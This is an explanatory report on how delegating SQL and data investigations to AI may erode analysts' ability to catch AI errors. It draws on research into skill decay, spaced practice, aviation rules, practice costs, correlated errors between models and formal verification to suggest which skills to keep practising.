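Catrinescu extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff and an AI that takes over more tasks each year. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it starts to run short of senior people. Juniors can become seniors only by practising on tasks that AI can't yet do, and there are fewer of these each year. The firm's lost output reaches 1.5% of its tasks by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Its capacity to do work that AI doesn't cover shrinks much more, by 41% to 79% over the same years.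 These dates depend on a guess about how quickly AI absorbs experts' knowledge, which Catrinescu calls the model's least certain number.

AI might also improve more slowly if it depends on people staying skilled. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models an economy in which AI learns from records of what workers do. Workers who delegate add little to those records that the AI didn't already know, and none of them bears the resulting loss. Making the AI twenty times as efficient at processing data doesn't solve the problem, because the AI can't extract knowledge that nobody recorded. In the model, when new workers start with little skill, they use AI for 88% of their work on average, but 39% would be best for the whole economy.

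*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) similarly finds that more accurate AI advice can eventually make people worse off, because they stop making the effort that produces shared knowledge. Cai acknowledges that the argument is weaker where outcomes are easy to verify, since AI can then learn from those outcomes. SQL is mostly easy to verify, and AI has become much better at it while people have been delegating more. An explanation of why sales fell is harder to verify, so the argument may apply better there. In either case, one data team's decision about its own routine work would make almost no difference.

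### Practice is uneven, and checking may be a separate skill

The model also assumes that skill falls in proportion to the practice a person gives up. In the first example, handing over 12.5% of tasks lowers skill by 12.5 points and leaves output 1.6% below the level without AI. If skill fell by only 10 points, output would be about 1% above that level. Experiments would have to determine how much practice a skill needs, but a person probably learns less from the five-hundredth count of daily sign-ups than from the fifth.

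Giving up the wrong tasks could equally do more harm than the model predicts. An analyst who has AI investigate every unexplained change in revenue but keeps doing the sign-up counts might lose only 10% of their hours of practice but most of their practice at diagnosis. Caosun and Aral also assume that using AI never builds skill, which they acknowledge excludes cases where it does. The customer-support agents who stayed more productive during AI outages may be one such case.

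Finally, in the model, one skill covers both doing the work and checking it. Huang and colleagues, whose model separates the two, find that when a worker falls short, the remedy that takes the fewest resources is often to improve their checking. The model overstates the harm of handing over queries if the ability to check them lasts longer than the ability to write them, and understates that harm if checking fades first, as the study of airline pilots suggests for diagnosing failures. Checking AI output might also give some practice, but in the model a task done with AI gives none.

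### Choosing which tasks to keep

The model's logic still gives a usable rule, even though its numbers don't transfer. An analyst should keep doing a task by hand if:

hours AI would save < hours eventually lost to missed errors × learning rate / (learning rate + discount rate)

In the earlier example of 40 investigations a week, a fall of 10 percentage points in the detection rate means losing 1.8 hours a week. Suppose that explaining one unexpected change in a figure by hand takes an hour longer than using AI, and that doing so every week prevents that fall. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount rate of 0.1, the weekly practice is worth 1.8 × 0.75, or about 1.35 hours a week. That is more than the extra hour it takes, so the analyst should keep the task. A manager with a discount rate of 0.33 would value the practice at only about 0.86 hours a week and would hand the task over to AI.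 When the two disagree, the decision should go to someone who will still be responsible for the team's work in five years.

The answer changes as AI improves. If the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the same practice is worth less than half an hour a week to either of them, and the task can be handed over. The 10-point effect is a guess until the team tests it, so it makes sense to keep the tasks where practice is worth much more than the time it takes, and not to argue over close cases.

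Most teams won't calculate this for every task, but they can rank tasks by how much checking practice each one gives for the time it takes. They can start by handing over tasks like the daily count of sign-ups, which repeat without variation and have an automatic test or a reliable outside total. The last tasks to hand over are those where the analyst has to decide which tables to join, work out why two totals disagree or choose between explanations for a change, because they exercise the knowledge a checker needs when there is nothing to compare the answer with.

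For tasks in between, the analyst can write down their own approach or expected answer before seeing the AI's. Caosun and Aral recommend this for law associates, who would draft their own analysis before seeing the AI version. This saves less time but keeps the person's judgement in use. Singh and colleagues note that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI on it.

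A junior should keep more than an experienced colleague does, including tasks such as writing simple joins, which the colleague can safely give away.

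## Planning and pricing practice without AI

An analyst who keeps some tasks to do by hand still has to decide how often to do them. Once a week or once a month may be enough to stay in practice, and the frequency largely determines how much time the practice takes. For more than a century, psychologists have studied how skills survive disuse. *The Doing* (2021), a review from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, points out that soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real. People who run automated systems have a similar problem with manual skills they rarely need.

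### How quickly unused skills fade

In 1998, the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles in which researchers tested people before and after a period without practice. Tatel (2023) summarises their findings in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. People lost almost nothing within a day. After a year or more, average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average person down to about the 8th percentile of the newly trained group. But about half of the results covered gaps of a week or less, and only 2% covered more than a year.

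Performance fell further on mental tasks (1.15 standard deviations) than on physical ones (0.75). Psychologists distinguish declarative knowledge (knowing that something is true) from procedural knowledge (knowing how to do something). Knowing that an inner join drops rows without a match is declarative knowledge, while tracing a wrong total back to its cause takes procedural knowledge. With enough repetition, people can carry out a procedure with little conscious effort, but they still have to recall a fact each time they need it.

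Checking an AI's query takes both kinds of knowledge and no physical skill, so the larger loss is probably the better estimate. It may still be too high, because the mental tasks in the 1998 review included memorising nonsense syllables. Data investigations have many steps, and a later meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, which Tatel also describes, found a loss of only 0.26 standard deviations on tasks with many steps, compared with 0.50 on tasks with few.

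Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, offer a less encouraging explanation for that difference. Tests of complicated tasks take longer, so people can relearn some of the skill during the test. Someone who checks a query in a minute or two, as people did in Sullivan and colleagues' study, rarely has that chance.

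Tatel's own meta-analysis covers 1,352 results, all for skills that involve physical movement, such as resuscitation. According to the published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), people lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months without practice, and half of the speed after about 13 months. If data work is similar, an analyst who still writes queries quickly could already be making more mistakes. Tatel thinks the true losses may be larger, because people often relearn during the test, and some practise between tests without the researchers knowing.

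Most of this research concerns people who had only recently learned the skill, and Tatel notes that few people practise enough during training for a skill to become automatic. An analyst who has written SQL daily for ten years probably loses the skill more slowly. One early researcher learned to type, stopped for 25 years and relearned faster than the first time. But nobody seems to have measured how quickly experienced analysts lose their skills.

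### Relearning and spaced practice

Relearning a skill usually takes less time than learning it did, and psychologists call the difference savings. Arthur, Naber and colleagues trained 81 students to run a simulated rescue from a burning oil rig. After five hours of training, the students averaged 141 points when working alone, up from 4 at the start. About 73 days later, without practice in between, they averaged 86. By the end of a two-hour refresher, they averaged 162. They had kept about 60% of their original gain and recovered the rest in less than half the original training time. The maximum score was 600, so they were still far from mastering the task, and some of the improvement during the refresher was probably new learning.

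The students also worked in teams of three, each taking one of three roles. After the break, teams whose members first did a mission alone, practising the whole task, lost 35 points, while teams that started together lost 93. Doing a team mission first, which gave each person practice at only one part of the task, didn't help people who then worked alone. An analyst who only words the request and reads the answer may likewise get little practice at the steps in between.

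What people learn from practice tends to last longer when they spread the practice over several sessions instead of doing it all at once. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006) note that reviews have often found this benefit, both for remembering information and for learning skills.

The evidence closest to office work comes from family doctors. *The Effect of Spaced Repetition on Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2025) reports a trial with 26,258 doctors and trainees who were answering quarterly medical questions. Researchers randomly chose some of them to see six of their earlier questions again, once or twice. These doctors later answered 58% of the questions correctly, compared with 43% for those who saw no repeats. At least a year after the repeats ended, everyone answered reworded versions of their questions. Those who had seen repeats scored 58%, and the others scored 52%. The benefit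 of 6 percentage points is modest, but it came from only six or twelve extra questions.

Spaced practice may also help people recognise what they don't know. Almanac's *Spaced Repetition Enhances Self-Rated Learning Confidence* (2025) describes research on 16,751 family doctors in which repeated questions brought their confidence closer to their knowledge. An analyst who knows they are weak at joins has more reason to check a join carefully. But neither study asked doctors to find mistakes in somebody else's work.

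Researchers have tested different gaps between practice sessions most thoroughly for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). In *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 475 nursing students to four short sessions spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart. All the students held a CPR certificate, but on average they failed the first test. By the fourth session, the score for rescue breaths had risen from 18% to 88% in the daily group and from 23% to 68% in the three-month group.

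The daily group did better partly because its members took each test only a day after their last session, so the study doesn't show which schedule produces longer-lasting skill. The quarterly result is more useful for planning maintenance practice because those students took each test before that day's training. Their scores measure what they had retained for three months, and they still improved every time.

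Other CPR studies differ on how often people need to practise. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of training in resuscitating children, found better results from monthly or more frequent sessions, and suggests that as little as two minutes a month can help. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between refreshers every three months and every six. CPR is also a short, fixed routine, while each data investigation is different, so an analyst may need longer and more varied sessions.

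Even so, these results suggest that keeping a skill could take much less time than some economic models imply. In Caosun and Aral's model, which Catrinescu also uses, a person's skill eventually settles at a level proportional to the share of tasks they do without AI. An analyst who does two of 40 weekly investigations by hand would end up with 5% of their potential skill. Keeping 80% would mean doing 32 by hand, which would give up 24 of the 30 hours a week that AI saves.

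The retention research suggests that the first few hours of practice help much more than later ones. Tatel found that people stayed more accurate when they had even occasional chances to practise. Two investigations a week might therefore preserve most of an analyst's skill rather than a twentieth of it, but nobody has measured this for people who check AI output.

The evidence on relearning also suggests that a person can regain a lost skill, as long as someone or something is still available to teach them. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), which simulates 100 people who delegate to AI, warns instead that the loss of human capability becomes irreversible beyond a critical threshold. A company that has lost everyone who understood its data would find recovery much harder than one person would.

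### Four ways to practise

Doing a real task by hand trains the widest range of skills. The analyst has to find the right tables, notice if a column's meaning has changed, and correct their own mistakes. The work also produces something the company needs. But it gives little practice at reading other people's queries, and the analyst learns less if nobody checks the result. They can get feedback by giving the AI the same task afterwards and tracing the cause of any difference, which may also catch their own errors.

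A quicker option is to attempt the problem before looking at the AI's answer. For an unexplained fall in sales, the analyst might write down three possible causes and a comparison to test each. This trains them to frame a problem and choose between explanations, but not to write or debug a query. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which students had to generate ideas before consulting an AI system. They did no better at first, but gained the most on a later task without AI. If each attempt takes five minutes, all 40 investigations would take more than three hours a week, so it makes sense to do this for only some.

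Predicting the result before running a query takes less than a minute. It trains a sense of what the data should look like, though not the ability to find out why a result is wrong. The prediction has to be specific. In the example of the shop with three orders worth 230, someone who expects "a bit over 200" will accept the wrong total of 250, while someone who expects three different orders will notice that the query counted only two. The analyst should predict the result before reading the AI's explanation, because one misled an analyst in the study by Gu and colleagues.

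Nobody appears to have tested whether making predictions maintains data skills. The trial with family doctors, which gave priority to repeating questions that doctors had answered confidently but wrongly, suggests a way to get more out of making predictions. An analyst could note how confident they are in each prediction and return to the confident ones that were wrong.

Looking for planted errors is direct practice at checking. When a company uses them for training instead of testing, it should tell analysts immediately which errors they missed and which correct outputs they wrongly flagged. The exercises should include correct queries and many kinds of error, or analysts may learn only to look for duplicated rows. A team could copy the doctors' schedule by giving each analyst six short queries every quarter, and later reworded versions of the ones they got wrong.

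Some companies already do similar things. The consultancy BCG describes "AI failure drills", in which training modules include made-up facts and unexpected answers. It also describes an Indian bank that holds a session without AI on the first Friday of each month, and a US telecommunications company that is introducing a yearly three-day hackathon without AI. The bank's schedule fits the research on spacing better than the yearly hackathon does, but its sessions consist of activities such as case discussions and sector briefings, which won't help anyone read a join. BCG gives no measurements of whether any of these activities preserve skill.

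### Trials of tools that add effort

Software can also make people think more while they use AI. Kewenig and colleagues asked 297 knowledge workers to write two professional briefs with an AI system. For the first brief, a randomly chosen group had to specify their goals and break the task into steps before the AI produced a draft. They wrote better briefs than the other group. Neither group had to plan this way for the second brief, but the group that had done so before still wrote better briefs and gave the AI clearer instructions. Three days later, they also remembered more about the topics.

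This is encouraging, but everyone used AI for both briefs, so the experiment doesn't show whether people became better at working without it. They also wrote both briefs in a single session. The people who had to do the extra steps rated the AI as less helpful, even though their work was better, so an employer that chooses software by staff satisfaction might remove a feature that was helping them.

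Another approach is to slightly increase the penalty for asking AI for help. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, participants earned one point for each correct solution, and each request for help lost some of them 0.1 points and others 0.18. People with the larger deduction asked for help about half as often, although the evidence for this difference is weak. When the researchers took the AI away, both groups were equally accurate, but those who had had the smaller deduction took 112 seconds per puzzle and the others 87. Participants were learning a new task, so this is better evidence about acquiring a skill than about keeping one.

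Assistance can also adapt to what a person is ready to learn. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) describes two experiments in which a total of 60 people learned to park or race in a driving simulator. A system that left them room to improve raised their unassisted skill up to seven times as much as standard assistance did. People using this system also had half as many collisions as those practising alone. Parking a car is very different from checking a query, but the result suggests that an assistant can be designed to build skill as well as complete the task.

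### How pilots stay in practice

Aviation already has rules for staying in practice. In the United States, a pilot must have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers. To fly in cloud by instruments alone, a pilot must have flown six instrument approaches in the previous six months and practised certain other manoeuvres. A pilot who falls short of the instrument requirement has another six months to catch up, including in an approved simulator, and after that must pass a proficiency check.

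Airline pilots use automation for much of each flight, so they can meet requirements like these and still get little practice at flying by hand. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually when conditions were suitable. It issued further advice on manual flying in 2017. Unlike the recent-experience rules, this advice is not legally binding.

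A data team could adopt a similar rule. For example, analysts might be allowed to approve budget figures only if they had explained six unexpected changes without AI in the past six months. Anyone who fell short would first do a set of practice cases. Analysts could work without AI on days when they have no urgent deadlines, as pilots practice in good weather. The rule should count investigations, not just queries written, because Casner and colleagues found that pilots' manual control held up better than their ability to diagnose failures.

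Rules that count experience don't measure how well someone performs. Based on the evidence from competitive programmers, Yao suggests using tests without AI as checkpoints. Such a test identifies people who have kept their skill, but it improves skill only if people practise for it. Announcing the test well in advance would give them a reason to practise.

### What practice costs

The illustrative analyst from earlier does 40 investigations a week. Doing two of them by hand would take 60 minutes each, instead of 15 with AI. These two hours of practice would add only 1.5 hours of work, or 3.75% of a 40-hour week, because the analyst would have spent half an hour on those investigations anyway. Two hours of separate exercises would add the full two hours, or 5% of the week, because they produce nothing the company needs.

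In the same example, an analyst who catches 80% of AI errors saves the company 5.4 hours a week more than one who catches 50%. If the analyst's detection rate would otherwise fall from 80% to 50%, practice pays for itself once it prevents this share of the decline:

break-even share = weekly cost of practice / weekly value of preventing the whole decline

To save as much time as it takes, doing two investigations by hand must prevent 1.5 / 5.4, or about 28%, of the decline in the analyst's detection rate. The rate would have to settle at 58% or more instead of 50%. If the AI makes errors in 1% of investigations instead of 5%, preventing the whole decline saves only about 1.1 hours a week, which is less than the 1.5 hours the practice takes.

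| Practice | Cost in hours a week | Share of the decline it must prevent if AI errs in 5% of cases | Share if AI errs in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two investigations by hand every week | 1.5 | 28% | Cannot pay |
| Two hours of exercises every week | 2.0 | 37% | Cannot pay |
| One investigation by hand every four weeks | 0.19 | 3% | 17% |
| Two hours of exercises every quarter | 0.15 | 3% | 14% |

The frequency of practice therefore matters as much as the AI's error rate. Two investigations a week stop being worthwhile when the AI's error rate falls below about 1.4%, even if they preserve the skill perfectly. Monthly or quarterly practice could still be worthwhile at 1%, provided it preserves some of the skill. Preparing the exercises also takes time, but a team can share them. If one person spends ten hours preparing a set for ten analysts, that adds an hour per analyst.

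Weekly practice looks less attractive after counting the mistakes the analyst may make when working by hand. If 3% of manual investigations are wrong and nobody notices, doing two a week loses the company 0.6 hours on average but also avoids about 0.3 hours of losses from AI errors. The net time lost to practice rises to about 1.8 hours a week, and the break-even share rises to 34%. Comparing the analyst's results with the AI's would probably catch some of those mistakes.

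The decline may also take years, while the practice uses time from the first week. With the learning rate of 0.3 and discount rate of 0.1 from Caosun and Aral's example, the 5.4 hours are worth only about 4 today, which raises the original break-even share from 28% to 37%.

An employer can measure how long investigations take and how often the AI gets them wrong, and can roughly estimate the harm from a missed error. But no study appears to have measured how much AI use lowers an analyst's detection rate, or how much of that decline practice prevents. The result depends heavily on both. If the detection rate would fall only from 80% to 70%, preventing the whole decline is worth 1.8 hours a week, and the two manual investigations would have to prevent 83% of it to justify the time they take.

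A company could run a randomised trial to test whether practice helps analysts catch AI errors, but showing a rise in the detection rate from 50% to 58% would take about 600 judgements of wrong outputs in each group, or 30 analysts reviewing 20 each. Most data teams are too small for that. They could reasonably start with one manual investigation a month and a short set of planted errors each quarter, which take so little time that even a small benefit would justify them. They can add more practice if their scores fall.

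### Who should pay, and how output targets discourage practice

Because trained analysts can leave, an employer may not want to pay for their practice. As Singh and colleagues explain, Gary Becker argued in 1962 that workers in a competitive market pay for general training by accepting lower wages while they train, and that firms share the cost only when the training is specific to them. Acemoglu and Pischke later showed that firms may also pay for general training if skilled workers earn only a little more than less skilled ones, because the firm then keeps part of the gain.

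An analyst who investigates a company's own data by hand practises SQL, which is a general skill, and also learns things specific to that company, such as how it defines its fiscal year. The employer benefits too for as long as the analyst stays, because it loses less time to missed errors. An employer that wants staff to use AI and holds them responsible for the results should therefore pay for this practice and schedule it in working hours. It has less reason to pay for practice with a database system it doesn't use, even if that would help the analyst find another job. Freelancers have to cover the cost themselves, by charging more or earning less.

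Targets that count finished work discourage practice even when the employer officially supports it. Two manual investigations take an extra 1.5 hours, in which the analyst could have completed six more with AI. The manager sees at the end of the week that six are missing, but may never see the errors that practice would have prevented. One executive told BCG that "winning at speed eliminates good debate", and speed can also displace practice. BCG surveyed 70 executives and found that only one company in ten had an organisation-wide strategy or targeted initiatives to prevent the loss of skills.

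The simplest solution is to lower the target by six investigations, or to count each manual investigation as four. Otherwise, analysts who follow the practice plan will look less productive than colleagues who ignore it. Employers can also reward the ability to check AI outputs. At CNIL, France's data protection authority, managers assess how well employees both use and challenge these outputs.

BCG reports that when Salesforce introduced revised evaluations alongside new technology, employees became anxious and performed worse. It is probably better to keep practice scores out of pay decisions, because an analyst whose bonus depends on getting every exercise right has a good reason to pick the ones they can already do.

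## Deciding when to let a skill lapse

An analyst who tried to keep up every skill that AI now covers would spend most of the hours it saves on practice, so some skills should lapse. Judging from history, this is often harmless.

### The case for letting go

Programmers once wrote in assembly language, where each line usually gives the processor a single small instruction, such as copying a number from memory. Compilers took over this work by translating programs from languages that are easier to write. Most programmers today can't write assembly and have little reason to regret that, because they can build much larger programs in these easier languages.

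SQL itself replaced an older skill. In a deliberately simplified account that Willison (2026) posted, companies used to pay programmers to write COBOL code whenever they wanted to search a large dataset. SQL then let people write a short specification of what they wanted, and the database did the rest. The programmers' job changed a little but didn't disappear.

Calculators are the best-studied example. Margondai and colleagues cite two research reviews, by Hembree and Dessart (1986) and Ellington (2003), covering 79 and 54 classroom studies. Students who used calculators got better at both calculation and problem-solving. Margondai and colleagues also cite an analysis of 57 studies in which older adults who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though healthier people may simply use more technology. That finding is reassuring about minds in general, but an analyst can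 learn little from it about any one skill.

People can also relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. As AI keeps improving, each hour of practice protects against fewer errors. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2025) asks whether losing basic skills matters if people get more done and the results are better. One engineer in Anthropic's 2025 staff survey said such skills were fading but no longer felt a need for them. But Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* notes that others worry about losing the skills for "critiquing code" as well as for writing it.

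### How far the comparisons hold

Programmers rarely check a compiler's output because a program has one exact meaning and the compiler translates it reliably. The same is true of a calculator multiplying 17 × 24. But a request in English can have several meanings, and an AI system can choose the wrong one and still produce a query that runs without an error, like the one that counted an order shipped in two parts as two orders and left out an order that hadn't shipped.

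The change from COBOL to SQL is a weak precedent because it replaced one exact language with another. Analysts need to check the translation from English to SQL, but they seldom need to check how the database carries out the query, since databases do this about as reliably as compilers translate programs.

The calculator studies took place in classrooms, where students were still having mathematics lessons, so they show that calculators can fit into good teaching but not that adults keep a skill after they stop using it. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI also differs from earlier tools because it takes over the thinking that puts an answer together, as well as storage and calculation. They describe this as a hypothesis with only limited early support. It seems most relevant when an analyst lets AI choose the tables, comparisons and explanation, and least relevant when the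 analyst dictates each step.

Relearning a skill helps only if people realise they need to. If an AI system is down for a week, the analyst knows immediately and can get out the old queries and a manual. But nothing prompts the analyst to study when the system returns a wrong total that looks plausible. Being able to relearn later is therefore a good reason to stop practising how to write queries, but a poor reason to stop practising how to notice mistakes in them.

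Better models will close part of the gap between English and SQL by misreading fewer requests. Companies can also give them more background, and the courier-bonus task in the simulated delivery business showed how much that can help. But sometimes the missing information is in neither the request nor the company's records. Suppose one request in 20 has two equally likely meanings and the records don't settle which is right. A model that writes perfect SQL but guesses the meaning would still get 2.5% of all requests wrong.

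The model can avoid this by asking which meaning the person intended, or by stating its assumption next to the answer. The person needs to know the business well enough to reply, but doesn't need to know SQL. As models improve, checkers will probably spend less effort finding bad joins and more working out exactly what they want to know.

A lower error rate doesn't always mean fewer errors. A team that requests 40 investigations a week at a 5% error rate gets two wrong ones. If the rate falls to 1% and the team responds by requesting 200 a week, it still gets two wrong ones and has much less time to check each investigation.

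### Tests, definitions and outside records

Letting a skill lapse is safer if something else catches the same errors. An automated data test is a small program that checks a rule, for example that every order number appears only once. It applies the rule the same way every time and takes almost no effort to rerun, but it has to run in the right place. In the shop example, the tables of orders and shipments are both correct, so tests on the stored tables would pass. The duplicate appears only when a query joins the two tables. A test on the query's result would find the duplicated order, but finding the missing order would require a second test that compares the result with the full list of orders. Tests also catch only the problems that somebody thought of in advance.

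Shared metric definitions prevent some errors. If "revenue" has one approved calculation, the AI system can select it instead of writing a new join every time. varunprajan describes how the payments company Block built two separate tools for its AI systems, one that uses approved definitions and another that writes custom queries for exploration. varunprajan warns against treating them as one tool, because users may then give custom queries the trust that only approved definitions deserve. An approved definition can also be wrong, and every report that uses it will then contain the same mistake, so comparing those reports won't reveal it. Somebody also still has to notice when the AI selects "orders placed" for a question about orders delivered.

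Reconciling figures with an independent record, such as the finance ledger, can reveal errors that nobody predicted, but it works best on totals. If an AI system sorts sales by the customer's billing address when the manager wanted the delivery address, the figures for each region may be badly wrong even though the total matches the ledger.

None of these methods would have helped much when the AI wrongly blamed a new checkout page for a fall in conversion, because the definitions and figures were correct.

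### Whether a second AI makes the same mistakes

A second AI system can review anything the first one produces, including its explanations. This helps less the more often the two make the same mistakes.

Software engineers had this problem long before AI. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. If the teams' mistakes were independent, the chance of a wrong majority would fall very quickly as more teams joined. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this partly to programmers reading ambiguous specifications in the same way. A vague question in English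 can cause the same problem. Hatton later showed that several versions can be more reliable than one even when their failures are related.

AI models share many mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, so a model from another company is a slightly better reviewer. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company made each model.

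These models are old, but a more recent test had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Suppose two AI systems each answer the same 1,000 data questions and each gets 50 wrong. An analyst looks only at the questions where their answers differ. If the errors were independent, this would expose nearly all of the first system's mistakes. Now suppose instead that 30 of the 50 questions are the same for both systems, and that they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those:

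| | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| First system wrong, answers differ | 32 |
| First system wrong, both give the same wrong answer | 18 |
| First system right, answers differ | 20 |

The comparison has a detection rate of 64% and a false alarm rate of about 2%, which is useful for something that takes no human time. With 87% agreement, the detection rate would fall to about 48%. The overlap of 30 questions is a guess, so a company would have to measure the overlap on its own queries. Wrong answers may vary more on open questions than on multiple-choice ones.

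Somebody still has to settle the 52 disagreements. Both systems are wrong in 12 of them, so that person can't just choose the better-looking answer. A second AI can greatly reduce the number of checks, but whoever does the rest needs as much skill as before and gets less routine practice.

Having one AI judge another's work has a similar weakness. When Kim and colleagues used strong models to grade other models' answers, the graders accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves, and so overrated less accurate models. Catalini and colleagues warn that this kind of review creates false confidence. Giving the second system different evidence should help, for instance by having it calculate the total from payment records without seeing the first query.

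Several models can still be useful for suggesting possibilities. In the Colombian test, at least one model gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, although the vote often failed to select it. An analyst could similarly ask three systems why sales fell, then work out which explanation fits the data. To do that, the analyst needs to be able to judge an explanation on its merits rather than by how many systems gave it.

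### What a formal proof guarantees

A formal proof shows that a program has a stated property for every permitted input, not only the ones somebody tested. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense while looking for a proof, because a small, trusted program called a proof checker rejects any invalid one. This removes much of the need for a person to read the proof.

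AI has recently made such proofs practical for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 existing tests that feed programs unusual inputs to see whether they crash. The proofs show that, for any input under 64 MB, the program would exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed built-in check. They assume a particular model of the computer and a program that does one thing at a time.

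This is a very strong guarantee of a narrow property, and the libraries could still have other bugs. A program could satisfy much of it by always exiting cleanly with the wrong answer. The researchers could start from existing tests because other people had already decided that crashes were unacceptable. A data question rarely comes with a property already chosen to check, and checking for crashes doesn't help, because the query that returned 250 didn't crash either.

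In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show that a checker can approve a program without confirming that it does what people want. They used another team's method to have Claude Opus 4.7 solve simple programming problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The checker accepted 99.1% of the solutions to one set of problems. But 94.7% of the accepted solutions didn't state what the result should be, so the checker had confirmed only basic properties, such as that the program would finish. Only 1.9% referred to a separately defined specification, though the researchers note that a solution without such a reference may still be correct.

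They also give an example of a specification that is too weak. A program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result isn't negative, so a program that returns 0 when given 5, 3 and 7 would pass. In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, every verified solution had to refer to a specification, yet 11% of them failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 15% on another.

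Faults can also lie outside the proof. AI agents wrote a program in Lean, another proof language, and proved it correct, but the programmer kirancodes found a bug in the software that runs Lean programs.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficult work shifts to specifying the right property and choosing the right assumptions. Their company sells this kind of work, but Vempaty and colleagues' results support their argument. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, adds that people need a property before they can verify it. An analyst could ask for a proof that a query adds up every order exactly once, but would first have to know that joins can duplicate or drop orders, and decide that unshipped orders count.

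### Four questions to ask

Before letting a skill lapse, a team should ask how often the AI is wrong at the task, what a missed error costs, whether an independent check exists, and how quickly someone could relearn the skill. The first three answers fit into the earlier calculation of what checking is worth:

value of the skill = tasks × AI error rate × share of errors that other checks miss × (cost of a missed error − cost of a caught error) × difference the skill makes to the detection rate

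For the analyst with 40 investigations a week, keeping the detection rate at 80% instead of 50% was worth 5.4 hours a week. If tests and reconciliation catch two thirds of the errors first, the value drops to 1.8 hours, barely more than the 1.5 hours needed to do two investigations by hand. Adding good tests can therefore justify less practice, much as a better AI can. The 1.8-hour figure assumes that the skill helps equally with the errors that remain. If the tests catch all the duplicated rows and leave only misread questions, practice at joins may be worth almost nothing, while knowledge of the business is worth as much as before.

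Relearning time matters when people can tell that they need the skill. Suppose an analyst has a one in ten chance each year of having to write SQL without AI, and would need 20 hours to get back into practice. Relearning would take an average of two hours a year, while one manual investigation every four weeks would take about ten. If the only reason to keep practicing were to prepare for working without AI, it would be better to let the skill lapse. Relearning time matters little when errors can go unnoticed, because people may not realize they need the skill.

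The answers are very different for three skills that analysts often treat as one:

| | Remembering SQL syntax | Reading joins | Judging an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is the AI wrong? | Very rarely | 3% to 4% of queries on new databases were wrong for any reason | Probably often. The best model solved about a third of the long tasks in the delivery simulation |
| What does a missed error cost? | Little, because a query with invalid syntax won't run | Anything from brief confusion to a wrong budget | Potentially the most, because people act on the explanation |
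| Is there an independent check? | Yes, the database itself | Sometimes, from row counts or an outside total | Rarely |
| How quickly could someone relearn it? | Probably hours or days | Probably days or weeks, with someone to explain the tables | Unknown, but probably slowest |
| Decision | Let it lapse | Keep it where people ask new questions | Keep it |

The relearning times are estimates, since nobody seems to have measured them for experienced analysts.

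Forgetting syntax is the closest of the three to forgetting assembly. An analyst who can't remember where a comma goes can ask the AI or look it up, and the database rejects most syntax errors. But the analyst still needs to know what the words in a query mean. Someone who forgets that a left join keeps unmatched orders may approve a wrong total.

Whether someone can let the skill of reading joins lapse depends on their job. A product manager who uses only approved, tested metrics can reasonably do so. The people who write those metric definitions and tests need to keep the skill, as does an analyst who answers questions nobody has asked before. Similarly, some specialists kept learning assembly after compilers took over, so they could build and repair the compilers. A data team needs at least two people who can read joins well, so it keeps the skill if one leaves.

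Judging explanations is the last skill a team should let lapse, because AI is least reliable at explaining, a convincing mistake can lead to an expensive decision, and tests and proofs offer little protection. Much of the skill doesn't depend on SQL. An analyst practises it by asking what else would have to be true if an explanation were correct, and which other causes would fit. A team can therefore drop syntax exercises and spend that time investigating unexplained changes in its figures.

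A team can test its choice by planting errors for analysts to find. If analysts who stop practising syntax still find as many a year later, with no more false alarms, they can continue without practising it. The team should ask the four questions again whenever it changes its AI system or moves to a new database, because either change can alter the error rate or make an old test useless. The rule assumes that the person once had the skill, so it doesn't apply to juniors who are still learning it.
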